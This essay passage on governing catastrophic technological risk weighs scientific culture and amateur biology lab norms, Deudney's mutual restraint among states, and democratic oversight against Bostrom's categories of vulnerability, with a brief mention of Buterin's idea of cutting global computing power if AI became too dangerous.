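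Nielsen is uneasy about answering every technological danger with more technology, because this gives more power to the people who design it. Buterin favours decentralised defence, but in January 2025 he suggested that the world might also need a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

### Scientists, states and citizens as restraints on one another

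Sundaram objects to treating governance as a choice between leaving scientists alone and controlling them from above, and defines it as everything that shapes a technology, including training, laboratory habits, funding and professional bodies. Amateur biology laboratories, for example, worry many people who study catastrophic risk, but many of these laboratories make members accept a code of ethics, and some interview applicants or require people to work in pairs or groups. In 2020, leaders of several such laboratories published a biosafety handbook with safety experts.

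The evidence comes partly from interviews with people who chose to join these laboratories. It is good evidence that amateur biology has rules, but someone planning an attack could avoid the laboratories altogether. Culture also restrains people less when someone else controls their careers. Sundaram notes that doctoral students in the natural sciences usually depend on a senior researcher for money, equipment and the choice of topic, so teaching them about catastrophic risk may change little unless their institutions support them.

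These methods are best suited to honest mistakes (Type 0), because colleagues who feel free to raise doubts may notice an error. They could also reduce Type 1 risks while a technique still requires a professional laboratory. They would do little about Type 2a, since a government can order secret weapons research and choose scientists willing to do it. They would also do little about Type 2b, because the people doing the damage are ordinary consumers and firms.

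In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to leave states without common restraints, but he regards an all-powerful world state as a danger too. He argues for an order in which states bind one another and nobody stands above them all, which he calls "negarchy" to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. One of his models is the United States before the Civil War, when the member states kept considerable power.

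Mutual restraint addresses Type 2a most directly, and it could help with Type 2b by making countries cut emissions together. Bostrom, by contrast, suggests that one dominant superpower might be enough. But the American example of mutual restraint ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, and the failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard it is to create such restraints between rivals. Deudney's approach would help against Type 1 only indirectly, for example by leaving fewer weapons and less nuclear material for terrorists to steal. It would not address Type 0 unless the states also checked one another's experiments for mistakes.

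In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small group with unusual values had too much influence over the study of human extinction, and that a much wider range of people should help judge which risks are acceptable. They also thought the field was too quick to dismiss slowing or stopping a technology as unrealistic. This is a reasonable challenge to Bostrom's ranking of the remedies, because it is hard to see why watching eight billion people would be easier than restraining a limited number of laboratories and companies.

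Democratic control could help with Type 0 by exposing experts' assumptions to people who do not share their enthusiasm, and with Type 2b by building public support for taxes and regulations. It offers less protection against Type 2a, because voters who fear a rival may also want to win an arms race. For Type 1, citizens could refuse to fund or permit a technology before it spreads, but a vote would not stop an attacker who already knew how to use it.

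Democracy also does not guarantee a mild remedy, since Bostrom expected the public to support mass imprisonment of innocent people after a few cities were destroyed. Courts and constitutional rights would then have to protect the innocent from the majority, when judges were as frightened as everyone else.
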